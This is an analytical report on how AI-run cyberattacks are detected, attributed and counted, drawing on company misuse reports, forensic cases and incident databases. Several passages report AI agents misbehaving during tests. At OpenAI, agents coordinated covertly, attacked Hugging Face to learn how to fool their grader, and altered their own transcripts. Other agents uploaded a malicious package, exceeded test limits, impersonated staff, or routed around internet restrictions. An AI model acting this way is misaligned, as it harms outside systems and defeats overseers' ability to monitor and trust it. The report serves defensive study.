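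Indicators such as internet addresses can help victims confirm an intrusion, but they would not have settled the argument about autonomy because they can't show whether Claude or a person decided what to do next. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for more relevant evidence, including prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to intervene. Only Anthropic and the attackers have that information. The report is good evidence that Claude carried out intrusion steps with limited supervision, but the 80–90% figure is the company's own estimate, which nobody outside it has been able to reproduce.

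Anthropic has since published more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September. The report lists indicators for several operations and includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. But The National (2026) quotes a social media user who objected that the new claims "cannot be verified" either.

### What the 2026 reports count

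The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares its main hacking cases with the two from 2025.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Break-ins or thefts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 report | At least 17 potentially affected | No separate figure |
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 report | Roughly 30 | A handful |
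| Russian espionage | More than 20, including some in plans only | Email from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Roughly 50 | At least three |
| Criminal attacks on AI companies | Roughly 30 in four days | No figure for these 30 |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

Adding up the columns would not give a meaningful total, because a "target" can be anything from a name in a plan to a company that lost its data. Victims are just as hard to count. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one victim or 200.

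Anthropic states that these cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". They can show what is possible, such as one person attacking dozens of organisations. They are weaker evidence for the report's claim that autonomous methods have spread to every class of attacker, because Anthropic chose them partly for their novelty. The report also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

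*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Autonomous intrusions like those in Anthropic's case studies are therefore unusual even among the accounts it bans.

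Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

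Changes in which accounts investigators document could explain much of the rise in the share of riskier accounts. The 832 accounts are only those with enough detail to classify, out of a larger number that Anthropic doesn't give. For example, if the company documented 50 riskier accounts and 100 low-risk ones in the first half, the riskier share would be 33%. If attackers behaved exactly the same way in the second half, but investigators concentrated on serious cases and documented 50 riskier accounts and only 40 low-risk ones, the share would rise to 56%. Anthropic changed its detectors at about the midpoint of the study, after the extortion and espionage cases. The rise may still be real, but the percentages alone can't show how much of it is.

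OpenAI's reports consist largely of case studies too. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains eight, on scams, covert influence operations and an operation OpenAI classes as "virtual targeting". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fake personas to criticise the United States and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. None of these cases is an intrusion, so a count of OpenAI's case studies would be a poor measure of hacking.

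Google's Threat Intelligence Group begins its investigations with attackers it already tracks. In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) described how government-backed groups used the web version of Gemini, Google's AI model. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* reports that Google saw gains in productivity but no new capabilities. By that November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had found attackers using malware that calls on AI while it runs. Google (2026) reported in February that attackers were using AI for research, phishing and malware, and that it had disabled accounts. In November, it disclosed the fully automated attack.

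Microsoft may provide an outside check on one of Anthropic's cases. The Russian group in the September report took over hotel Wi-Fi systems and redirected guests to malware. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. If Microsoft worked from victims' machines, as security firms often do, it saw the effects of the same operation that Anthropic saw the attackers using Claude for. That would support Anthropic's account of the attacks, but not of how much work Claude did.

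### Google DeepMind's catalogue of misuse

Log data can also help researchers design laboratory tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The researchers combined these with records of ordinary attacks and selected seven common types, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown software flaws. They considered how often each type occurred, how much damage it could do and how much AI might help.

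The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that required the most time, money or skill from attackers. They used Google's records of past intrusions and asked experts for estimates. They chose 50 hacking challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, but only about 6% of attempts at exploiting software flaws. The researchers concluded that existing tests did too little to measure skills such as evasion, where AI already showed promise.

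The 12,000 attempts include activities that are not attacks, such as asking about a published software flaw, inventing company profiles and brainstorming a publicity campaign. The catalogue covers Gemini use by known state-linked groups from more than 20 countries. If these were the same 40 or so groups as in Google's January 2025 report, each made about 300 attempts on average, though a few busy groups could account for most of the total. The catalogue excludes criminals without state links, groups that Google had not yet identified and users of other companies' models.

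These gaps matter less for choosing realistic tests, which requires a good variety of examples. They matter more when the researchers weight attack techniques by prevalence, because spies and ransomware gangs want different things from a model. The catalogue may also be out of date, because it reflects Gemini use up to early 2025, much of it presumably in a chat window. By contrast, 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude Code, which can run commands itself.

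### Attackers outside the logs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had no record of most of the Artex activity that the FBI examined, because it relied mainly on Chinese models. A Chinese company may have logged some of that activity, but not any that used open-weight models running on the attackers' own machines.

Requests made with stolen access are harder to classify. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the account holder's expense. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so the requests blended in with the real owners' requests. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's logs list these requests under the names of innocent customers, so one attacker can look like several customers, each with mostly normal activity.

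Unauthorised resellers cause the opposite problem, because many buyers can share one account. Anthropic found a group of Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking resellers that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic passwords. A hacker who bought this service would have thought Claude was helping, but the requests would not have appeared in Anthropic's logs.

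Attackers can also divide their work between different AI companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company would then have only part of the evidence, which may not be enough to recognise an attack.

The effect on trends can be large. Malicious use recorded by a company, *R*, depends on three quantities:

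*R* = *M* × *c* × *d*

Here *M* is all malicious use of AI for hacking, *c* is the share that passes through the company's monitored services (its coverage), and *d* is the fraction of that share the company detects. Suppose the company detects every malicious operation on its monitored services. In the first year there are 100 operations, 80% of them on those services, so it records 80. In the second year there are 300, but only 30% use those services, so it records 90. The company's count rises by only 12.5% even though malicious use has tripled.

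| Coverage in the second year | Operations recorded | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | +200% |
| 50% | 150 | +87.5% |
| 30% | 90 | +12.5% |
| 20% | 60 | −25% |

Better detection can raise the count. If coverage falls to 30% as before, but the company detects half of the monitored operations in the first year and all of them in the second, its count rises from 40 to 90, an increase of 125%. That is closer to the true increase only because the better detection partly offsets the lower coverage.

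Better safeguards can drive attackers to models that nobody monitors, so a fall in detections could mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched models. Graham, arguing for limits on chip exports to China, said that Anthropic could detect the espionage group because it used an American model. If China had equally good models, Graham said, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers had used Claude at all, and suggested that they wanted people to notice.

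Nobody has published a good estimate of coverage. One way to estimate it would be to examine attackers' own servers, as the FBI did with Artex, and record which models the attackers used and how they paid for access. If 30% of a representative sample used a particular company's service, the company could divide its count by 0.3 to correct for coverage. The Artex installations could provide a first sample, but attackers who use one framework may not choose the same models as other attackers.

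### What outsiders cannot check

AI companies don't publish their full detection rules because attackers would use them to avoid detection. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a rise in detections came from more attacks or from a new rule. They also don't know how many accounts the investigators reviewed, how many turned out to be honest security testers, or how many cases the company left out of its reports. A company may withhold a case to protect a victim or a police investigation, or for commercial reasons.

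The lack of denominators also makes reassuring findings hard to interpret. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most powerful models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and credited Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to carry out harmful tasks. That explanation is plausible, but a count of zero has the same limits here as in a honeypot.

Companies could publish some of this without helping attackers. Monthly totals of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and cleared, and the dates of major changes to the detection rules, would reveal little about the rules themselves. A company that still had its old logs could also run its current detectors on a sample from each earlier month, so that an increase caused by a new rule wouldn't be mistaken for an increase in attackers. An outside auditor with access to a random sample of flagged and unflagged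 accounts could estimate how often the detectors flagged legitimate users and how often they missed attackers, but not how many attackers were using other tools.

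## Investigations of single intrusions

Investigators who arrive after a break-in usually can't read the attacker's instructions, as AI companies can, so they have to work from what the attacker left on the victim's systems. They can often reconstruct the events to the second without learning whether a person, a script or an AI agent chose each step. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which AI agents used standard hacking tools but left distinct operational traces. People use the same tools, so finding one on a server is weak evidence that an AI agent was involved, and investigators have to rely on the other traces.

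### Grades of evidence

Command logs list what an intruder ran on a machine, unless the intruder deleted them. Cloud providers keep their own records of requests to a customer's account, including each request's time, source address and the identity used. Malware can contain prompts for a language model. The most informative files, such as a harness's settings and its transcripts of the model's work, normally stay on the attacker's server. Investigators see them only if the attacker makes a mistake or the authorities seize the server.

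A trace is strong evidence if AI agents leave it much more often than other attackers do. In terms of Bayes' rule:

odds of an agent after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace | agent) / P(trace | no agent)

Suppose an investigator thinks that agents run one in ten intrusions of a certain kind, so the odds that an agent ran a given one are 1 to 9. A burst of fast commands that is 1.5 times as likely from an agent as from anyone else raises the probability from 10% to 14%. A transcript of a model's reasoning that is 1,000 times as likely from an agent raises it from 10% to 99%.

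Weak traces can add up, but only if they are independent. Three independent clues that each double the odds would raise a 10% probability to 47%. But speed, tidy code and a lack of typing errors could all come from one well-tested script, and would then count as closer to one clue than three.

| Grade | Trace | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Session logs with a model's reasoning and the commands it ran | Scripts don't reason, and the log shows what the AI decided |
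| Strong | Prompts in malware, or harness files on the attacker's server | They show that someone set up an AI, but not always that it did the damage |
| Moderate | A framework's console on the server that launched the attack | A person may have worked by hand from the same server |
| Moderate | Commands that correct the specific fault in an unexpected error message | Few scripts can do this, but people can |
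| Weak | Speed or a large number of targets | Ordinary scripts have both |
| Weak | Tidy code or odd comments | At most they suggest that AI helped write the code, perhaps for someone else |

### CyberStrikeAI in Amazon's cloud

Elastic, a security company, investigated an intrusion that it describes as AI-run and that is linked to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source offensive framework. Its report, *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, traces the attacker through CloudTrail, Amazon's record of API calls (requests from a program to a cloud service). The attacker made 56 of these calls in 141 milliseconds and used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days.

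The burst averages one call every 2.5 milliseconds. Even at only ten tokens per call, a model would have needed to produce about 4,000 tokens per second, more than 25 times the speed estimated for the suspected agent in Amazon's honeypot. A single model therefore can't have written each call after seeing the result of the last. It could have written all 56 calls beforehand, or a short program to make them, and let the harness send them at once, but a person could have prepared the same batch. The speed is evidence that software sent the calls, but it barely helps to determine whether a model was behind them.

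Harmless software produces similar bursts. Elastic's detection rule guidance, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, lists inventory scripts, monitoring systems and security scanners among the likely causes of false alarms.

The slower parts of the 16 days could show more clearly whether a script or an agent made the calls. If the eight identities had different permissions, a simple script would probably send the same list of calls under each one and collect the refusals, while an agent would be more likely to read the refusals and adjust its next calls. A match between the attacking addresses and a server running CyberStrikeAI would also be better evidence than the 141 milliseconds, though it wouldn't show how much the operator did by hand.

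The same caution applies to an earlier case reported by the security company Sysdig and described in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026). The attackers started with stolen credentials, gained full control of an Amazon environment in under ten minutes and compromised 19 identities.

Files from attackers' own servers can reveal differences in AI involvement that are not visible from outside. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three exposed servers that TrendAI, a security company, examined. On one, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, from finding weaknesses to writing reports. The second belonged to a person who led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to help with planning and tools. On the third, an experienced operator had used AI only to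 develop tools and scripts, in at least six campaigns since January. AI ran only the first operation, but a count of attacks involving AI could include all three.

TrendAI identified at least 19 organisations that CyberStrikeAI had checked for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation had a report in the same format and an index of evidence. This is good evidence of an automated process, but the shared format could come from a template as easily as from an agent's judgement. Not all 19 organisations are confirmed victims, and TrendAI could not tell which models the attackers had used.

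### DeepSeek and Hermes Agent

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described the most detailed set of attacker's files in findings published on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder, which exposed access keys, attack scripts, target lists, the command history and the agent's session logs to anyone who found the address. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team could read the hacker's instructions to the models and see various attacks being tested.

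One session, from 7 May, shows the agent choosing its own targets. The agent started with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 servers running it. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort, compared how widely ten families of software were used, and moved on to n8n, which automates office tasks. It chose n8n partly because some published attack code for it was popular.

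A search listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent then scanned more than 50 others, again without success, and the recovered log ends there.

Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker to the agent after the initial task. Together with the agent's written reasons for changing targets, this is strong evidence of autonomy. The evidence that the autonomous attacks failed is equally strong, because every confirmed breach came from campaigns that Unit 42 classes as manual. In those campaigns, the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. A database entry that read "AI-enabled campaign, 14 systems breached" would be literally true but misleading, because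 it would attribute the hacker's manual breaches to the AI.

The hacker may still have had help from AI in the manual campaigns. The folders holding the attack code were marked as trusted in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the hacker had switched off storage of Codex's responses. Unit 42 could not verify that Codex had done any of the work, but considered the overlap with the successful campaigns notable. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

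The logs don't fully support some of Unit 42's conclusions. Unit 42 credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual target analysis in minutes, but a person with the same search engine and a short script could check the versions of 40 servers in an afternoon. It also says the attacks failed narrowly, since only the targets' settings stopped them. But finding a target with vulnerable settings is much of the work in this kind of hacking, and the agent hadn't managed it.

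Evidence from exposed servers, like evidence from exposed consoles, overrepresents careless attackers. In this case, the agent itself made the mistake. If agents expose their operators more often than people expose themselves, investigators will find a larger share of AI-run attacks than of other attacks, making AI-run attacks look more common than they are.

### Attacks on 1,200 websites

In autumn 2026, a researcher watched an AI-run campaign while it was under way. BNN Bloomberg's *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that the campaign began on 25 September and targeted more than 1,200 sites, mostly online stores.

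Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that a group called NorForge found more than 20 control panels for the attacks, which used Cairn, one of the frameworks named by the NCSC. Antipov's *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (2026) adds that the hacker used DeepSeek and Claude Code. Control panels are probably much better evidence of AI agents than anything in the victims' logs, because the operator manages the agents from them.

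Reuters could not determine whether the hacker stole any data, so the campaign shows that agents can get into many sites cheaply but not what the victims lost. Radar Digital puts the cost at around $5 per project, and IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) puts it at about $50 in tokens per breached site. These figures are compatible if a project was one website, since 1,200 attempts would then cost $6,000, or at most $60 for each of 100 successful breaches. Their agreement does not independently confirm the cost, because both estimates may come from the same panels.

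The number of articles about an intrusion doesn't show whether it was independently confirmed. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) is the Reuters story under a slightly different headline, so a database built from news searches could easily record the campaign twice.

Shared tools can lead to the opposite mistake of treating separate campaigns as one. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes other intrusions that used Cairn. Because anyone can download the framework, its presence in two attacks doesn't show that the same person was behind both.

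### The European Commission

Much less evidence is public about the October attack on the European Commission, though its investigators may have a great deal. *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying, "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools." Regnier did not name a tool or an attacker. The link to Artex comes from an EU official who told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it.

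CERT-EU has publicly warned that several attackers around the world have used Artex in recent weeks. The warning shows that CERT-EU was tracking the tool but doesn't mention the attack on the Commission. Because Artex leaves no copy on the victim's computer, CERT-EU presumably relied on indirect traces. An Artex console at an attacking address would be better evidence than the label on incoming web requests, because attackers can fake the label.

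It is just as unclear how much of the work the AI did. Martin reports that Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which could mean anything from attack code written with a chatbot to an intrusion run by agents. Regnier also said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but the Commission could say what kind of evidence it has without revealing its defences.

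Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never before reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool, though earlier attacks may have gone unreported. For now, an incident database would most accurately record that the victim confirmed the use of AI, that an unnamed official identified Artex, and that the level of autonomy is unknown.

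### PromptLock

Even strong evidence that malware uses AI does not show that an attack took place. On 26 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for security programs to check. The program contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran the scripts that the model wrote in reply. The scripts searched a computer's files, copied some of them and encrypted them.

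PromptLock turned out to be a university prototype. Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering had built it for the study *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz and colleagues, 2025) and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. Nothing in the files showed that they were academic work. The researchers contacted ESET, which updated its announcement in early September.

ESET was right that PromptLock used AI. It had also said from the start that the malware looked like a proof of concept and that it had seen no attacks with it, but this caution was easy to miss next to the words "first known AI-powered ransomware". The Bitcoin address in the prompts also suggested that PromptLock was not a criminal's work. It appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, so a real extortionist could not have collected the money.

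The mistake was treating a program as an incident. Prompts in malware show what the program can do, but only a victim or an attempted attack shows that someone has used it. Anyone who counted PromptLock as an attack in August 2025 should have removed it from their count in September, and a database that never revises its entries would still list it as one.

### Agents that came from tests

The New York University prototype harmed nobody, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations during tests, with no criminal involved.

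The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, some found that they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the system as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

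Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

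Nobody could have worked out that motive from Hugging Face's server logs alone. The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Few investigators of a criminal attack will ever have this much evidence of the strongest grade.

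The investigation still had weaknesses. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also researched how to alter their own transcripts, and found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all of them small. Investigators who recover an agent's logs should therefore compare them with records the agent could not change, such as those of the systems it attacked.

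Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. According to its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, a method criminals use to reach people who install the package. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases but judged the behaviour misaligned.

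A small oversight can send an agent after a real target. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from Irregular, a company that builds AI evaluations, describes a test in which a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model tried to get into the real domain. These attempts would have looked like deliberate targeting to the domain's owner.

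Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in late July. In 10 of 122 test runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so a database could reasonably record 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had disabled some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, without explicitly telling them what they were prohibited from doing online. When AISI detected the activity, it declared an incident and ended the tests, which the owner of an attacked system could not have done.

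In three events in October, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* attributes the events to an outside alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data. Criminal attackers also commonly probe websites and pose as employees, so without the link to Trajectory Labs, these events could have been counted in statistics as an attempted AI-run intrusion by unknown attackers.

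Some agents are even harder to trace because they act through other people's services. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 30,000 scans on urlquery.net, a web security service, that may have come from agents. The agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access, and tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. A target that looked up the visitor's address would presumably have found urlquery.net rather than the company running the agents.

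The researchers separate higher-confidence from moderate-confidence evidence, and link at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. The clearest activity goes back to 6 March, more than six months before their report. Their follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), adds two failed hacking attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national library and archives. Most of the other activity it describes was aggressive collection of public data, which is a separate category from hacking.

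Victims may not notice such visits until somebody tells them what to look for. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that it had found unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents on its sites after starting its own investigation. Which cases are known therefore depends partly on who has searched their old logs.

### Telling criminals from testers

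An agent that tries passwords on a company's server leaves much the same records no matter who launched it. Agent frameworks don't help identify the operator either, because security testers and criminals use the same ones.

Prompts are excellent evidence that an AI took part, but they don't establish whether the operator intended the intrusion either. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. An agent that strays from a real evaluation may have a very similar prompt, written by an operator who believes it. An investigator who recovers such a prompt needs outside evidence to tell whether the test was genuine and whether it covered the system in question.

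| Who launched the agent | What could identify them | What the response should add |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal or spy | A ransom demand, stolen data for sale, or servers from earlier attacks | Preserve evidence for the police, and warn other likely victims |
| An authorised tester | Written permission that the organisation's own managers can confirm | Check that the tester stayed within the agreed limits |
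| A tester whose agent strayed | The tester's own logs, or details of the test in the agent's messages | Get the tester to stop every related run, keep the logs and delete any copied data |

In the first hour, the victim rarely knows which row of the table applies. Unless it can immediately confirm an authorised test, it should block the intruder and replace any exposed passwords. After that, the best course depends on who operates the agent. Calling an AI company can stop hundreds of agents at once, whereas contacting a criminal may prompt them to destroy evidence. An agent that came from a test may still have caused harm, since others may have installed a malicious package or copied exposed data in the meantime.

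Testers could make their agents much easier to recognise by sending all test traffic through a fixed set of published internet addresses, with a telephone number that someone answers at any hour. Labels on the traffic would not be enough, because attackers can copy them, as one did in hrbrmstr's honeypots. Faking the source address of a working two-way connection is much harder. But a published list would not cover agents that reach the internet through an unplanned route, such as urlquery.net. Testers would therefore also need to search their own logs for unintended connections and warn the owners of the systems they reached.

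## Counts of published incidents and the incentives to report

Investigators usually publish one case at a time. Several projects collect and count these reports, along with those from AI companies, governments and the press, to find out whether AI hacking is becoming more common. These counts can cover many years and countries, but they include an attack only if somebody noticed it, linked it to AI and wrote about it.

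### The AI Hacking Incidents record

As of 17 November 2026, the database *AI Hacking Incidents* contained 289 attacks since January 2023. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, built it over a few weeks that autumn to find out how much attackers really use AI (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*).

| Year | Published attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
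|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column combines autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks, so it roughly matches the definition of AI-run attacks used here. In the other attacks, AI only helped a person.

Miessler includes an operation if an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has reported it, and AI use is stated or credibly suspected. Each entry has one of three grades. In the 146 "confirmed" attacks, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written. The other 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's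 own claims.

The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, not whether they succeeded. One "confirmed" entry is an attempt to fool staff at LastPass, a password manager company, by faking its chief executive's voice.

"Hacking" has a broad meaning in this database. Ten of the 27 entries for 2024 involve deepfakes or cloned voices, such as the fake video call that deceived the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. Another eight concern groups that used ChatGPT. Miessler dates all eight to February or October, when OpenAI published reports on such groups, so about 30% of the year's count depends on when one company published.

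Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from only one, and Miessler knows of the remaining 31 only through other incident databases. The entries for 119 attacks include the name of the AI model. These entries probably overrepresent models from companies that publish reports on misuse, since such a company can always name its own product. A ranking of models by how often they appear would therefore partly reflect how open their developers are about misuse.

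Miessler also keeps an index of 154 open-source harnesses for attacking systems. Published reports link 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups and seven to confirmed breaches. Attackers may have used some of the other 140 without anyone reporting it.

### A database with a wider scope

The AI Incident Database is older and covers harm from AI of every kind. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". The database's editorial guide distinguishes a report, which is evidence, from an incident, which is the editors' account of an event. For each incident, the database lists who developed the AI, who deployed it and who was harmed or nearly harmed.

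An incident from June 2026 shows how a count depends on its scope. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident fits the AI Incident Database, but it poorly fits Miessler's description of attackers using AI, because no attacker was directing the agent. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) separately tracks agents that escaped, exceeded their task or acted without authorisation.

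The other event is a flood of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a site that distributes software for programmers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Information security* listing, researchers linked the packages to OpenAI agents. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages, but could not confirm that AI had written them. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but the company had not verified the claims about malicious uploads. An editor has to decide whether this evidence is enough for an entry.

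Other databases have looser rules. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news about AI and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. One entry, *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), records a general warning about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Its AI-generated summary mentions "a surge in data breaches", but the explanation of why the entry qualifies notes that nobody has reported any harm.

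*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, about 24 times as many as Miessler's database. Its table has a column for software flaw reference numbers, which suggests that many entries are weaknesses rather than attacks. Totals can vary widely depending on what a database includes, so a total is hard to interpret without its inclusion rule.

### What a rise in published attacks can mean

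The number of published attacks is roughly a product of four factors:

published = *A* × *d* × *r* × *p*

Here *A* is the number of attacks that involve AI, *d* is the chance that somebody detects an attack, *r* is the chance that they recognise the use of AI, and *p* is the chance that the incident is then published. A rise in any of the four raises the count. The invented figures below assume no increase in attacks, yet give nearly the same totals as Miessler's database.

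| Factor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks involving AI | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of detection | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of recognising AI | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of publication | 50% | 75% |
| **Published attacks** | **80** | **180** |

The chance of recognising AI very likely rose in 2026. Investigators learned what the control consoles of Artex and similar frameworks look like, and the FBI published traits of AI agents. The chance of publication probably rose too, because AI hacking became a major news story. The chance of detection could have risen or fallen. AI companies improved their detectors, but they could no longer observe attackers who switched to open-weight models.

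The database's count also depends on a fifth factor, the chance that its compiler finds a report. Miessler started the database in autumn 2026 and had to search for older reports, and those from 2023 are presumably harder to find than recent ones.

The number of attacks probably also rose. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and internet scans found thousands of new Artex consoles. But Miessler's totals can't show how much attacks increased. The 2026 total covers 321 days, and at the same pace the full year would reach about 201 incidents, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. Actual attacks grew much less than that if better recognition and more publicity account for most of the increase, though they may have grown more if many attackers moved to models that nobody monitors.

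### The share of AI-run attacks

The share of published attacks that AI ran is a somewhat better signal than the total. Let *V* be the overall chance that an attack is detected, recognised and published, which is *d* × *r* × *p*. Comparing AI-run with AI-assisted attacks gives

published AI-run / published AI-assisted = (*A*run / *A*assisted) × (*V*run / *V*assisted)

If publicity makes both kinds of attack twice as likely to appear in print, *V*run / *V*assisted does not change. It also stays the same if a compiler finds more of the recent reports, as long as the increase is proportionally equal for both kinds.

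In 2025, publishers reported 13 AI-run attacks and 67 AI-assisted ones, a ratio of 0.19. In 2026, they reported 79 and 98, a ratio of 0.81. Changes in reporting alone could explain this fourfold rise only if AI-run attacks had become four times as likely to be reported, relative to AI-assisted ones.

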